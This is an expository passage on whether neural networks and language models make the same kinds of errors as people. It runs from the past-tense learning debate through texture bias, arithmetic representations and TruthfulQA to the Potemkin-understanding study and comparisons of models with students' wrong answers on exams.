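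Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network with a layer of input units and a layer of output units. Each input unit stood for a feature of three neighbouring sounds in a verb, and each output unit stood for a similar feature of its past tense. No unit stood for a word, a stem or the ending "-ed". When an output unit was wrongly on or off, the program slightly adjusted the connections leading to it. Rumelhart and McClelland compare the result to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, not from a plan.

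Rumelhart and McClelland's network first learned the past tenses of ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then of 410 more, most of them regular. At first it got the common irregular verbs right, then it overregularised them, and then it got them right again, much as children were thought to do. For irregular verbs it had not been trained on, it produced "catched" and "digged". Training on the many regular verbs that share sounds with "catch" had strengthened the connections that add a "t" or "d". They concluded that children "need not figure out what the rules are, nor even that there are rules".

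If a network with no stored rule is as likely to produce "catched" as a child who has one, the error favours neither explanation. Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, replied by examining the network's other errors. Rumelhart and McClelland had also tested it on 72 new regular verbs:

| Verb | A past tense the network produced |
|---|---|
| mail | membled |
| tour | toureder |
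| squat | squawked |
| type | typeded |
| sip | sept |

For six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", the network produced no answer strong enough to count. Pinker and Prince pointed out that no adult says "membled" or is unable to produce a past tense for "soak". Someone who adds "-ed" to any verb can ignore how the verb sounds, but the network's only input was the sound. Either mechanism can produce "catched", but an error such as "membled" distinguishes them.

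Pinker and Prince counted the network's answers for 24 of the 72 verbs as failures. The network often gave a right and a wrong answer together, and Rumelhart and McClelland found the correct form among its answers for 60 verbs. Its success rate was therefore 67 or 83 per cent, depending on how one scores a double answer. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people would be unlikely to say "membled" or "toureder", but noted that children in Berko's experiment gave invented verbs the regular ending only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that children eventually master the past tense, whereas the network was still making these errors after about 190 rounds of training. They compared a theory that explains only errors to a model of a car engine that imitates its failure to start on cold mornings by doing nothing.

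Pinker and Prince also showed that overregularisation does not require a network. They sketched a learner that forms a narrow rule for each verb it encounters, merges rules that make the same change, and counts how many verbs support each rule. To choose a past tense, it multiplies this count by how closely the new verb fits the rule. For "speak", the rule learned from "spoke" might have a fit of 0.75 and one supporting verb, for a score of 0.75. The regular rule might have a fit of only 0.2 and two supporting verbs, for a score of 0.4. Once four verbs support the regular rule, its score rises to 0.8, and the learner switches from "spoke" to "speaked". They did not offer this as a serious theory of children, but it shows that a learner with explicit rules can get worse before it gets better for much the same reason as the network.

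The two sides also disagreed about what children say. Rumelhart and McClelland cited studies in which children added "-ed" to past-tense forms, as in "camed" and "wented", and did so more often as they got older. Their network showed a similar trend. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) describes such blends as rare, and holds that children say "ated" only if they have mistaken "ate" for the present tense. On that account, the child applies the ordinary rule to the wrong stem, while the network combines the irregular and regular past forms. A researcher could test this by checking whether children who say "ated" also sometimes say "I'm ating", as they should if they think "ate" is the present tense.

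### One design, many sets of errors

Kirov and Cotterell tested whether Pinker and Prince's criticisms applied to modern networks by training an encoder-decoder on four-fifths of a list of 4,039 verbs. In an encoder-decoder, one network reads the verb sound by sound and a second, linked network produces the past tense in the same way. The model learned the training verbs almost perfectly and got about 99 per cent of new regular verbs right. When it got a new irregular verb wrong, the error was always an overregularisation such as "throwed", and it never produced forms like "ated".

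Kirov and Cotterell call these errors human-like, but the network also made a few stranger errors on new regular verbs, such as "thun" for "thin" and "drooled" for "drawl". Kirov and Cotterell note that children rarely give a regular verb an irregular past tense. *Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns* reports that children do occasionally say "brang" and "bote", but "bring" and "bite" are already irregular verbs.

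The network's past-tense forms for individual verbs fluctuated, but it showed no overall U-shaped curve. It switched between "misleaded" and "misled" several times before settling on "misled" at the 41st pass through the training list. Some researchers have reported similar fluctuations in children.

For a finer comparison, Kirov and Cotterell used data that Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had published in 2003. People had heard invented verbs such as "rife" and supplied a past tense, which might be "rifed" or "rofe". Kirov and Cotterell ranked the forms by how often people produced them and by the probability the network gave them, then correlated the two rankings. The network's ranking correlated more strongly with people's than did the ranking from a rule-based program that Albright and Hayes had written.

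*Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) repeated the comparison with networks of the same design that started training from different random numbers. All of them mastered the real verbs, but they varied widely on the invented ones.

| Model | Correlation with people, regular forms | Correlation with people, irregular forms |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov and Cotterell's network | 0.48 | 0.45 |
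| Albright and Hayes's rules, as tested by Kirov and Cotterell | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Corkery and colleagues' networks, taken singly | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.23 to 0.41 |
| Fifty of their networks, pooled | 0.45 | 0.19 |

A single design produced many different sets of errors, which is the reverse of the many-to-one problem. The networks usually agreed on the best past tense for an invented verb but rarely on the second best. A researcher who compares people with one trained network therefore can't tell whether a good match comes from the design or from lucky starting weights.

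Corkery and colleagues pooled fifty networks because each one might correspond to one person. The pooled networks followed the broad trends in people's answers, but for four invented verbs they ranked an irregular form above the regular one that people nearly always chose. The older rule-based program matched people most closely on six of eight measures. The networks matched people better if training stopped after ten passes, but at that point they got only 6.5 per cent of real irregular verbs right, far fewer than an adult would.

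In English, it is hard to tell whether a learner has found the regular past-tense ending or the most common one, because "-ed" is both. In German, no plural ending covers most nouns. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reports that German speakers varied a great deal in the plurals they gave invented nouns, and used two of the endings more when a noun sounded unusual. Encoder-decoder networks favoured the most common ending, varied less, and did not use those two endings more for unusual-sounding nouns.

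Research on language models faces a similar difficulty. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues studied how GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They gave GPT-J's training text to two simpler programs. One was Albright and Hayes's rule learner, and the other compared each new adjective with adjectives it had stored. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity", and those in "-ish" take "-ness". Both programs predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for these adjectives, just as two subtraction rules both give 24 for 47 − 23. For adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous", which vary more, the program that made comparisons predicted GPT-J's choices much better.

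GPT-J was also sensitive to how often each word appeared in its training text, even for the regular endings. Kirov and Cotterell cite evidence that people generalise from how many different words follow a pattern and give little weight to how often each word occurs. If that is right, GPT-J can form the same noun as a person through a different mechanism.

Researchers still dispute whether people form the past tense with a separate rule or with a network. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, list predictions that do not depend on the form of any error. If people have a separate rule, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, it should apply to all verbs in the same way, and brain damage should be able to impair it alone. If they use a network, the opposite should hold in each case. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut judged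 it unclear who had won.

### Errors on the way to a perfect score

Siegler's balance-scale rules met the same challenge. In 1989 McClelland trained a network on balance-scale problems, with separate groups of units for weight and distance. The examples varied weight more often than distance, so the connections for weight grew first. As training went on, the network's answers fitted Rule 1, then Rule 2 and then Rule 3, although it contained none of these rules. The two accounts make different predictions for problems with a small difference in weight and a very large one in distance. A child who follows Rule 1 should ignore the distance, whereas in a network it can outweigh the weight. Ferretti and Butterfield (1986) found that children's answers did depend on the size of the difference, which favoured the network account. But Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007) sorted networks of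 a later design by their whole pattern of answers, and concluded that the resulting groups did not match those found among children.

These networks all learned by gradient descent, the same gradual adjustment of connections that engineers use to train image networks. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) investigated whether other ways of learning would produce the same mistakes in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*. They gave a small network eight living things, such as an oak, a robin and a salmon, and 15 properties, such as having roots or being able to fly. To vary the learning method, they changed how strongly the output fed back into the middle layer and how much the network strengthened connections between units that were active together, which is called Hebbian learning.

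Many of the methods learned every property of every item perfectly, so their final scores would not distinguish them. Only gradient descent and methods close to it also learned in the way children do. They learned broad distinctions such as plant and animal before finer ones such as oak and pine, and their errors fell in sudden steps. For a time, they also made errors that psychologists call illusory correlations, such as a child's belief that worms have bones.

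This error can arise even if none of the training examples are false. Suppose a network's estimate of whether a worm has bones is the sum of two parts, one for animals in general and one for worms. The network learns the first part early because that part applies to many items, and the estimate rises to 0.7. Later the network learns that worms are an exception, the second part falls to −0.7, and the estimate returns to 0. A method that learned both parts at the same rate would never make this mistake.

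Networks trained by the different methods also extended new facts differently. When the experimenters taught a network trained by gradient descent that an oak had some new property, it eventually extended the property to the pine more than to the animals. A network trained by another method, which emphasised the difference between closely related items, did not show this pattern even at the end of training.

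Even so, we cannot identify the method from the errors alone, because the region includes several methods besides gradient descent and also depends on the task. Cao and colleagues point out that strongly Hebbian learning might produce the same stages if the inputs themselves were arranged in families, which they were not in this experiment.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can examine or alter the inside of a network, and in several cases this has changed how they interpret its errors.

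Texture bias is one example. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) introduced cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's matched the shape, compared with 22 per cent of ResNet-50's. Retraining the network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, raised its figure to 81 per cent, so it could learn to rely on shape.

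In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that networks that classified images by texture still contained information about shape. Such a network resembles the imaginary monkey that recognises people but also accepts anything red. Its errors show which cue prevails but don't reveal which other cues it can detect. They traced much of the bias to the way engineers prepare training pictures. A network often trained on small parts of photographs has little chance to use the outline of the whole animal.

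Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected to the forced choice between two cues. They removed shape, texture or colour from pictures one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, the networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small edges and contours. That could also explain original errors such as "elephant", since the wrinkles of elephant skin are a texture to us but are also made up of small contours. For several years, most researchers had considered only the texture explanation.

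A confusion matrix can mislead in a similar way. Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2017), in *Freudian Slips*, trained an image network to recognise animal families and studied which ones it confused. The confusions reflected larger groups, such as orders and suborders, that nobody had taught it. *Freudian Slips* concluded that the network had inferred more of the biological classification than its training required. But related animals tend to look alike, so a network that relied only on appearance would make many of the same confusions. Hedgehogs would be a useful test because they look more like porcupines but are more closely related to shrews.

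Language models' arithmetic errors led researchers to suspect that the models represent numbers digit by digit, a hypothesis they could check inside the model. If a model adding 347 and 128 represented the rough size of the answer, its errors should be close to 475, such as 474 or 477. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that errors are often spread across the digits instead, so a model might answer 375 or 485. Levy and Geva then trained simple programs to read numbers from the model's internal activity, and these could recover the separate digits well, but not the value of the whole number. Each digit seemed to have a position on a circle, with 9 next to 0, and changing that position could change the model's answer.

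In this case, the model's internal representations supported what its errors had suggested. The errors alone would have been weaker evidence, because a pupil who adds in columns and forgets to carry also gets one digit wrong, answering 465, without using circles. Digits also seem to be only part of how models represent numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes models that represent a number on a kind of spiral, which combines several circles with a component that grows with the number's size.

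Accurate predictions can reveal even less about the mechanism behind them than errors do. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the paths of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force proportional to the product of two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything similar, the researchers trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions of other forces. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

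Applied to the board game Othello, the same method showed more clearly what networks had learned instead of the intended concept. Networks trained on sequences of moves tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. One would expect this error from a network that tracks which moves are legal, which is all its training task requires, rather than where every piece is.

The extra training may, however, fail to bring out knowledge the network has. Accurate predictions of the orbits can't show whether it has that knowledge, because one can predict orbits without any idea of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar networks trained under different conditions. With some changes to the training, a network fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions, roughly as Kepler had. When it could use only the most recent positions, it developed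 internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces.

### Mistakes copied from people

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether language models repeat popular misconceptions from their training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as the common belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at reproducing what people write.

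To check whether larger models did worse on these questions for some unrelated reason, such as odd wording, Lin and colleagues changed a few words in each question so that it no longer invited a misconception. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions, which is good evidence that the original errors came from the training text. The models they tested date from before developers routinely trained models on people's ratings. The questions have also been public for years, so a high score today could partly reflect memory of the answers.

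People also pick up the belief about knuckles from one another, so in this case the person and the model may both be copying. The possibility of copying matters more for errors that psychologists attribute to how people think. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5, and psychologists take this as a sign of hasty reasoning. A language model that answers 10 cents may be repeating an answer that appeared hundreds of times in its training data.

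In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by generating new puzzles. They used the theory that people treat one statement as raising a question and the next as answering it. For example, suppose that either Ann has a cat and a dog, or Ben has a fish and a parrot, or both. We are then told that Ann has a cat. Many people would conclude that she also has a dog, because the second statement seems to settle which half of the first is true. But Ben may have the fish and the parrot, while Ann has a cat but no dog.

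The researchers generated 383 problems and gave them to 38 models. More capable models did not get more of them right, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the ones the theory predicts for people (a modest correlation of 0.36). People commit the fallacy less often when the order of the statements is reversed, because "Ann has a cat" then comes before any question it could answer. Reversing the order also reduced the fallacy in many of the models.

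Since the problems were new, the models can't have memorised the wrong answers. But they could have learned the faulty reasoning from text by people who reason that way, and might have picked up the effect of order from the same text. The test distinguishes copying an answer from applying a general process, but it doesn't show that the process arose independently of people's mistakes.

Researchers can also trace an error to a stage of training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) examined more than 30 biases known from research on people. They took models whose first stage of training used different text and swapped the examples used in their later training. Models that shared their first stage had more similar biases than models that shared only the later examples. This rules out the later examples as the main source of the biases, but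 the models could have either copied them or developed their own during the first stage.

A language model that produces "throwed" may have generalised from regular verbs, or it may have copied the word from a children's story in its training data. To find out which, a researcher would have to remove the mistake from the training text, train a model on the rest, and see whether it still made the mistake. This is hard to do with billions of documents, but the past-tense networks come close on a small scale. Kirov and Cotterell trained their network on a list that contained only correct past tenses, so it can't have copied "throwed".

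## Whether language models misunderstand concepts as people do

Language models now take many exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when a good mark on such an exam is evidence that a model understands the subject. They formally stated the assumption behind these exams, that whoever takes them makes roughly the same kinds of mistakes as people, and then looked for models that could define a concept correctly but not use it.

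### Keystones and potemkins

The framework starts with all the pieces of text relevant to a concept. For *haiku*, these include poems and proposed definitions. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function that labels each piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation is correct. H is the set of interpretations that people might have, and M is the set that language models might have.

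The argument relies on H being small. A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Poems could be wrongly sorted into haikus and non-haikus in an enormous number of ways, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that in practice people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, each of which produces a regular pattern of errors. For example, someone who thinks the form is 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

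An examiner therefore needs only a few questions. A *keystone set* is a smallest possible set of questions that only someone with the right concept gets all right. Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any three-line poem. The table shows how they would judge three poems. The last row shows the judgments of a system that counts syllables correctly except in rare words, perhaps because it processes text in pieces that don't match syllables.

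| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem in everyday words | 5-8-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem with the word "chrysanthemum" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| Person who thinks the form is 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| System that miscounts rare words | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |

The second poem is a keystone set on its own, because people with either misunderstanding wrongly call it a haiku. The system classifies that poem correctly but then gets the chrysanthemum poem wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin*, after the sham Potemkin villages, for an item that a model gets wrong despite answering every keystone question on the concept correctly.

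### What the argument proves

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are a valid test of language models if M and H are the same set. This is true, but it is enough for every interpretation in M to also be in H. A model that passes then has an interpretation that a person might have, and the correct interpretation is the only one of those that passes. The test remains valid even if people have misunderstandings that no model shares.

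The paper's abstract goes beyond what the proof supports. According to the abstract, exams written for people are valid for models *only* if models misunderstand concepts in ways that mirror human misunderstandings. But a system that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does can still fail the keystone questions. For example, a system might accept as a haiku any three-line poem whose middle line has an even number of syllables. Probably no person has ever thought this, but the system would fail because it would accept the 5-8-5 poem. The exams are valid exactly when every mistaken interpretation in M gives a wrong answer to at least one keystone question.

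So a misunderstanding that no person has can make an exam invalid, but doesn't always, and a longer exam is safer than a minimal one. An examiner who added the chrysanthemum poem would catch the system in the last row, but she would have no reason to add it unless she already knew about this kind of error.

The framework also doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings. An interpretation gives each poem a fixed label, and mislabeling a single poem makes it a misunderstanding. By this definition, a poet who has written haikus for forty years would lack the concept if they miscounted one line. This matters for the experiment because it counts errors in using a concept without separating slips from faulty rules.

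### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and eleven psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time.

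When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could use the concept in three ways:

- **Classifying.** The model judged whether something was an example of the concept. The literary examples included recent competition poems that the models could not have seen in training. For the biases, the models read 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
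- **Generating.** The model wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as a passage about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The researchers doubled the classification rate so that 1 would correspond to guessing, because a model that guesses between yes and no will be wrong half the time. The models therefore misclassified about 27.5 per cent of the examples. The researchers did not double the other two rates.

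The totals don't show the large differences between the three fields. The next table gives the percentage of wrong answers after undoing the doubling. The rows for the fields are simple averages of the seven models' published rates.

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
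| All answers together | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In game theory, the models were much better at recognising examples than at producing them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task. But these tasks imposed an auxiliary demand, because they added conditions that went beyond understanding the concept. For example, an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. A model had to invent a game with nine possible outcomes, of which a specified number were Pareto optimal, sometimes without using any number twice. Many people who can explain Pareto optimality would find this hard without pencil and paper. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so it largely determines the overall rate for editing.

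The models were better at writing examples of the biases than at recognising them. This may be because a model can make up a blatant case of catastrophising, whereas a real post about a secretive girlfriend is open to more than one reading. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority label counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong even when one of the psychologists agreed with it.

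One could object that a single correct definition is weak evidence of understanding, since we might not trust a student who can recite the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and checked whether it then got ten further questions right. The extra requirement improved the results only modestly. We would expect this if models have misunderstandings that a few questions can't rule out, but random slips would have the same effect. If a model misjudges a random 10 per cent of examples, getting five right doesn't make it any more likely to get the next ten right, and it will get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time.

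### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a definite but mistaken version of it, like the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, or it may apply different standards on different occasions. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each item to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an example. The *incoherence score* is twice the share of items on which the model contradicted itself, so 0 means no contradictions and 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The overall score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves on 11 per cent of items.

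In the researchers' leading example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme. The researchers call this combination "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", which seems too strong, because people also write bad rhymes and notice them afterwards. GPT-4o's last answer suggests that its concept of rhyme was sound and that it failed in writing the poem.

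A low score would not show that a model has the right concept either, because a pupil who consistently followed a faulty subtraction rule would score 0.

The second procedure has a model grade its own answers. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it has to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and write a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then grades both versions, and each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. Overall, 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected, which gives a potemkin rate of 0.62 when doubled in the same way.

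Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both are failures. If it accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the failure, so the true number can only be higher. In one example, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins but later rejected that answer, so the mistake was in the grading.

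The reasoning is sound for the share of items on which the model made at least one mistake, but the model has more than one chance to make a mistake on each item. Suppose it answers 15 per cent of its questions wrongly and misjudges a random 20 per cent of the answers it grades. It will rightly reject 12 per cent of all its answers and wrongly reject another 17 per cent. Doubling the total of 29 per cent gives a rate of 0.58, although the model answers 85 per cent of the questions correctly. The model was also instructed to pass an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, so it might reject a right answer because of a poor explanation. The rate also rises when the model is asked to introduce an error, fails to do so, and then correctly passes the altered answer.

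The two measures also rank the models very differently. The table gives the percentages without doubling.

| Model | Contradicted itself about its own examples | Graded its own answers unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

If both procedures measured how well a model grasps concepts, we would expect the same models to do badly on both. Some of the difference in results may be because one task is harder. In the first, a model can choose an obvious non-example, such as a haiku with six lines, whereas the second requires an error that is hard to see. If so, the second procedure partly measures how well a model spots small errors.

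### Whether people would do better

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the three use tasks. They judged "qualitatively" that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' errors, and printed examples to support this. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how much of the 27.5 per cent is unique to models.

The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* makes the same objection and disputes the idea of a keystone, because students do pass exams by memorising definitions. It also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse, but its corrected table wrongly halves the rates for generating and editing, which had never been doubled. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people would get fewer than 20 to 30 per cent wrong. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't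 people* likewise points out that exams do not always reflect what students can do.

People can also state a rule correctly and misapply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Lupyan on odd and even numbers. People who could correctly explain how to tell them apart often mistook 798 for an odd number, and many of those who got it right still said that 798 was "less even" than 400. If a correct definition were a keystone for the concept *even number*, nobody who gave one should have made these errors. If these people understood the concept and slipped, then a model that defines a haiku and miscounts a line may have slipped too.

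How well people reason logically depends heavily on what the problem is about, which psychologists call a *content effect*. For example, the argument "all birds lay eggs, and robins lay eggs, so robins are birds" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow because other animals also lay eggs. People are more likely to accept such an argument than one with the same form but a conclusion they don't believe, such as that snakes are birds, even though both are invalid for the same reason.

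Some language models have shown similar effects. *CogGym* (2026), a project for comparing people and machines on a large scale, cites two relevant studies. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2022 that models show human-like content effects in reasoning. In 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that human-like reasoning biases had emerged in earlier models but disappeared in ChatGPT. A similarity between people and one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

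The potemkin rates call for the same caution, because all the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. The closest study is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which also compares what a model produces with how it evaluates concepts. In that study, the model first classifies an exam question as depending on a concept, such as opportunity cost, or only on facts, such as those about the Industrial Revolution.

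*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models know software engineering terms well and notice when one appears in the wrong context. But they often fail to notice that a definition is incomplete, and they reject some correct definitions. A model that writes a good definition may therefore be unable to recognise one, which is a further reason not to rely on definitions as tests of understanding.

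*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) has the human baseline that the potemkin study lacks. Its questions concern words such as "this" and "that", which contrast near things with far ones. On average, only about 0.5 per cent of people chose an answer that accepted two incompatible options, but models often did. This is good evidence that models make an error people hardly ever make, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand "this" and "that", because the study suggests that they were falling back on a general strategy for answering puzzles.

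Models can also differ from people without making errors. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the properties that 21 models listed for abstract concepts with those people had listed in earlier experiments. The models mentioned feelings and other internal states less often than people did, and their lists correlated very poorly with people's but well with one another's. Larger models were no closer to people. However, the models did reasonably well when asked to rate concepts instead of describing them, so the lists may understate what the models represent.

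### One word that changes the answer

The best evidence that models and people make similar mistakes comes from Studdiford and Lupyan, who gave 142 people and 46 models two-choice questions about everyday events. In one question, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models nearly always answered correctly. When the soup was on the table instead, both often still answered that it would get warmer.

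People answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Their accuracy depended on details that should not matter. For example, if a city is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him. People got 64 per cent of such questions right, but 58 per cent when a nearby object such as a painting was north of him. The wording mattered too. People and models could work out that if Ali pushes on a wagon and it moves, he must be behind it. But when told that he was in the wagon and pushed on it, they usually failed to see that it would not move.

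Carelessness alone doesn't explain these wrong answers. A second group of 70 people answered some of the same questions twice. Someone who missed a question the first time had 3.8 times the odds of missing it again, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

Of the 46 models, Google's gemma-4-12b resembled people most. Across 22 combinations of topic and wording, its answers had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy. That is higher than for the typical model, and it was calculated over groups of questions, on which quite different learners can agree. On a further set of questions that differed only in the object they mentioned, the correlation was 0.40, which is moderate but harder to explain by some topics being more difficult than others.

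The new questions also produced the largest difference. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly said the coffee would get colder. With stew in place of coffee, fewer than 1 per cent gave the same answer.

A score below 1 per cent is far worse than guessing, so people must have had a reason for their answer. They may have assumed that a story wouldn't mention the stove unless it affected the stew. Piaget's repeated question may have misled children in a similar way. People would make this assumption less readily about coffee, which they seldom heat on a stove once it is on the table. If they did assume this about the stew, the answer "warmer" comes partly from a sensible reading of an odd story. A model that gives the same answer would then share people's expectations about stories, which it could have learned from text, but not necessarily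 a fault in their causal reasoning.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude instead that people and models both rely on pattern matching. On this view, a learner responds to the whole situation, including its irrelevant details, without first reducing it to an abstract structure. To test this in the models, they examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They recorded a head's activity on one question and inserted it while the model was processing another. For some heads, this changed the answer more when the two questions differed in an irrelevant object, such as a painting or a mountain, while for others it had more effect when the questions differed in the relation, such as north or south.

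The models had both heads that responded to content and heads that responded to relations, so they did represent the abstract relations. But switching off the content heads made the models' answers less like people's much faster than switching off random heads did. Switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The researchers found the same pattern across 15 models.

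This is strong evidence about why these models resemble people, but removing the content heads also lowered the models' accuracy more, so some of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. The evidence that people share the mechanism is weaker. Researchers can't switch off parts of the participants' minds, so they have to infer a shared mechanism from shared errors, which raises the many-to-one problem again.

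The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent, both well above the human average. As with kappa, a learner can match people less well simply because it makes fewer mistakes, so the lower resemblance doesn't show that these models' remaining errors are strange.

### The wrong answers that students choose

Keystone questions work for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people also do. One can compare misunderstandings more directly by checking which wrong answer a model gives. For *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected 3,202 four-option exam questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, each answered by at least 50 students. The students got 60.5 per cent right on average. The researchers then gave the questions to ten models from the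 Qwen and Llama families.

When the models erred, they chose the students' most common wrong answer between 49 and 59 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have matched it a third of the time. The smallest Qwen model made 1,781 errors and the largest only 435, but their errors were of a fairly similar kind, since 52 per cent of the smallest model's and 59 per cent of the largest model's matched the students' most common wrong answer.

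In those tests, the model was given all four options and chose a letter. When Liu and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option separately, the match fell to between 39 and 44 per cent. They suggest that the lettered format is closer to what students do, since students compare the options. But the drop also means that a model's apparent misconceptions depend on how researchers ask the question, which should not be true of a stable misconception.

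Students who err do not always choose the most common wrong answer either, so a match of 59 per cent is not necessarily low. If 20 per cent of students choose wrong answer B, 12 per cent choose C and 8 per cent choose D, only half of those who err choose B. Liu and colleagues do not report this figure for their students, so we can't tell whether the models chose the most common wrong answer more or less often than a typical student who erred.

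They also looked at how much probability the models gave each wrong option. With letters, these probabilities correlated modestly with students' choices (0.28 to 0.37). Some of that correlation may not reflect shared misconceptions, since a wrong answer that is nearly right will attract anyone who half knows the subject, whatever the reason for the gap in their knowledge.

The study can't rule out that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't, because the wrong options in a good multiple-choice question reflect mistakes that students are known to make. A model whose own answer is not among the four options may pick one of those mistakes instead. To detect a non-human error, researchers have to let people and models write their own answers to the same questions, then work out what rule would have produced each wrong answer.

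## Recovering rules from errors on abstract puzzles

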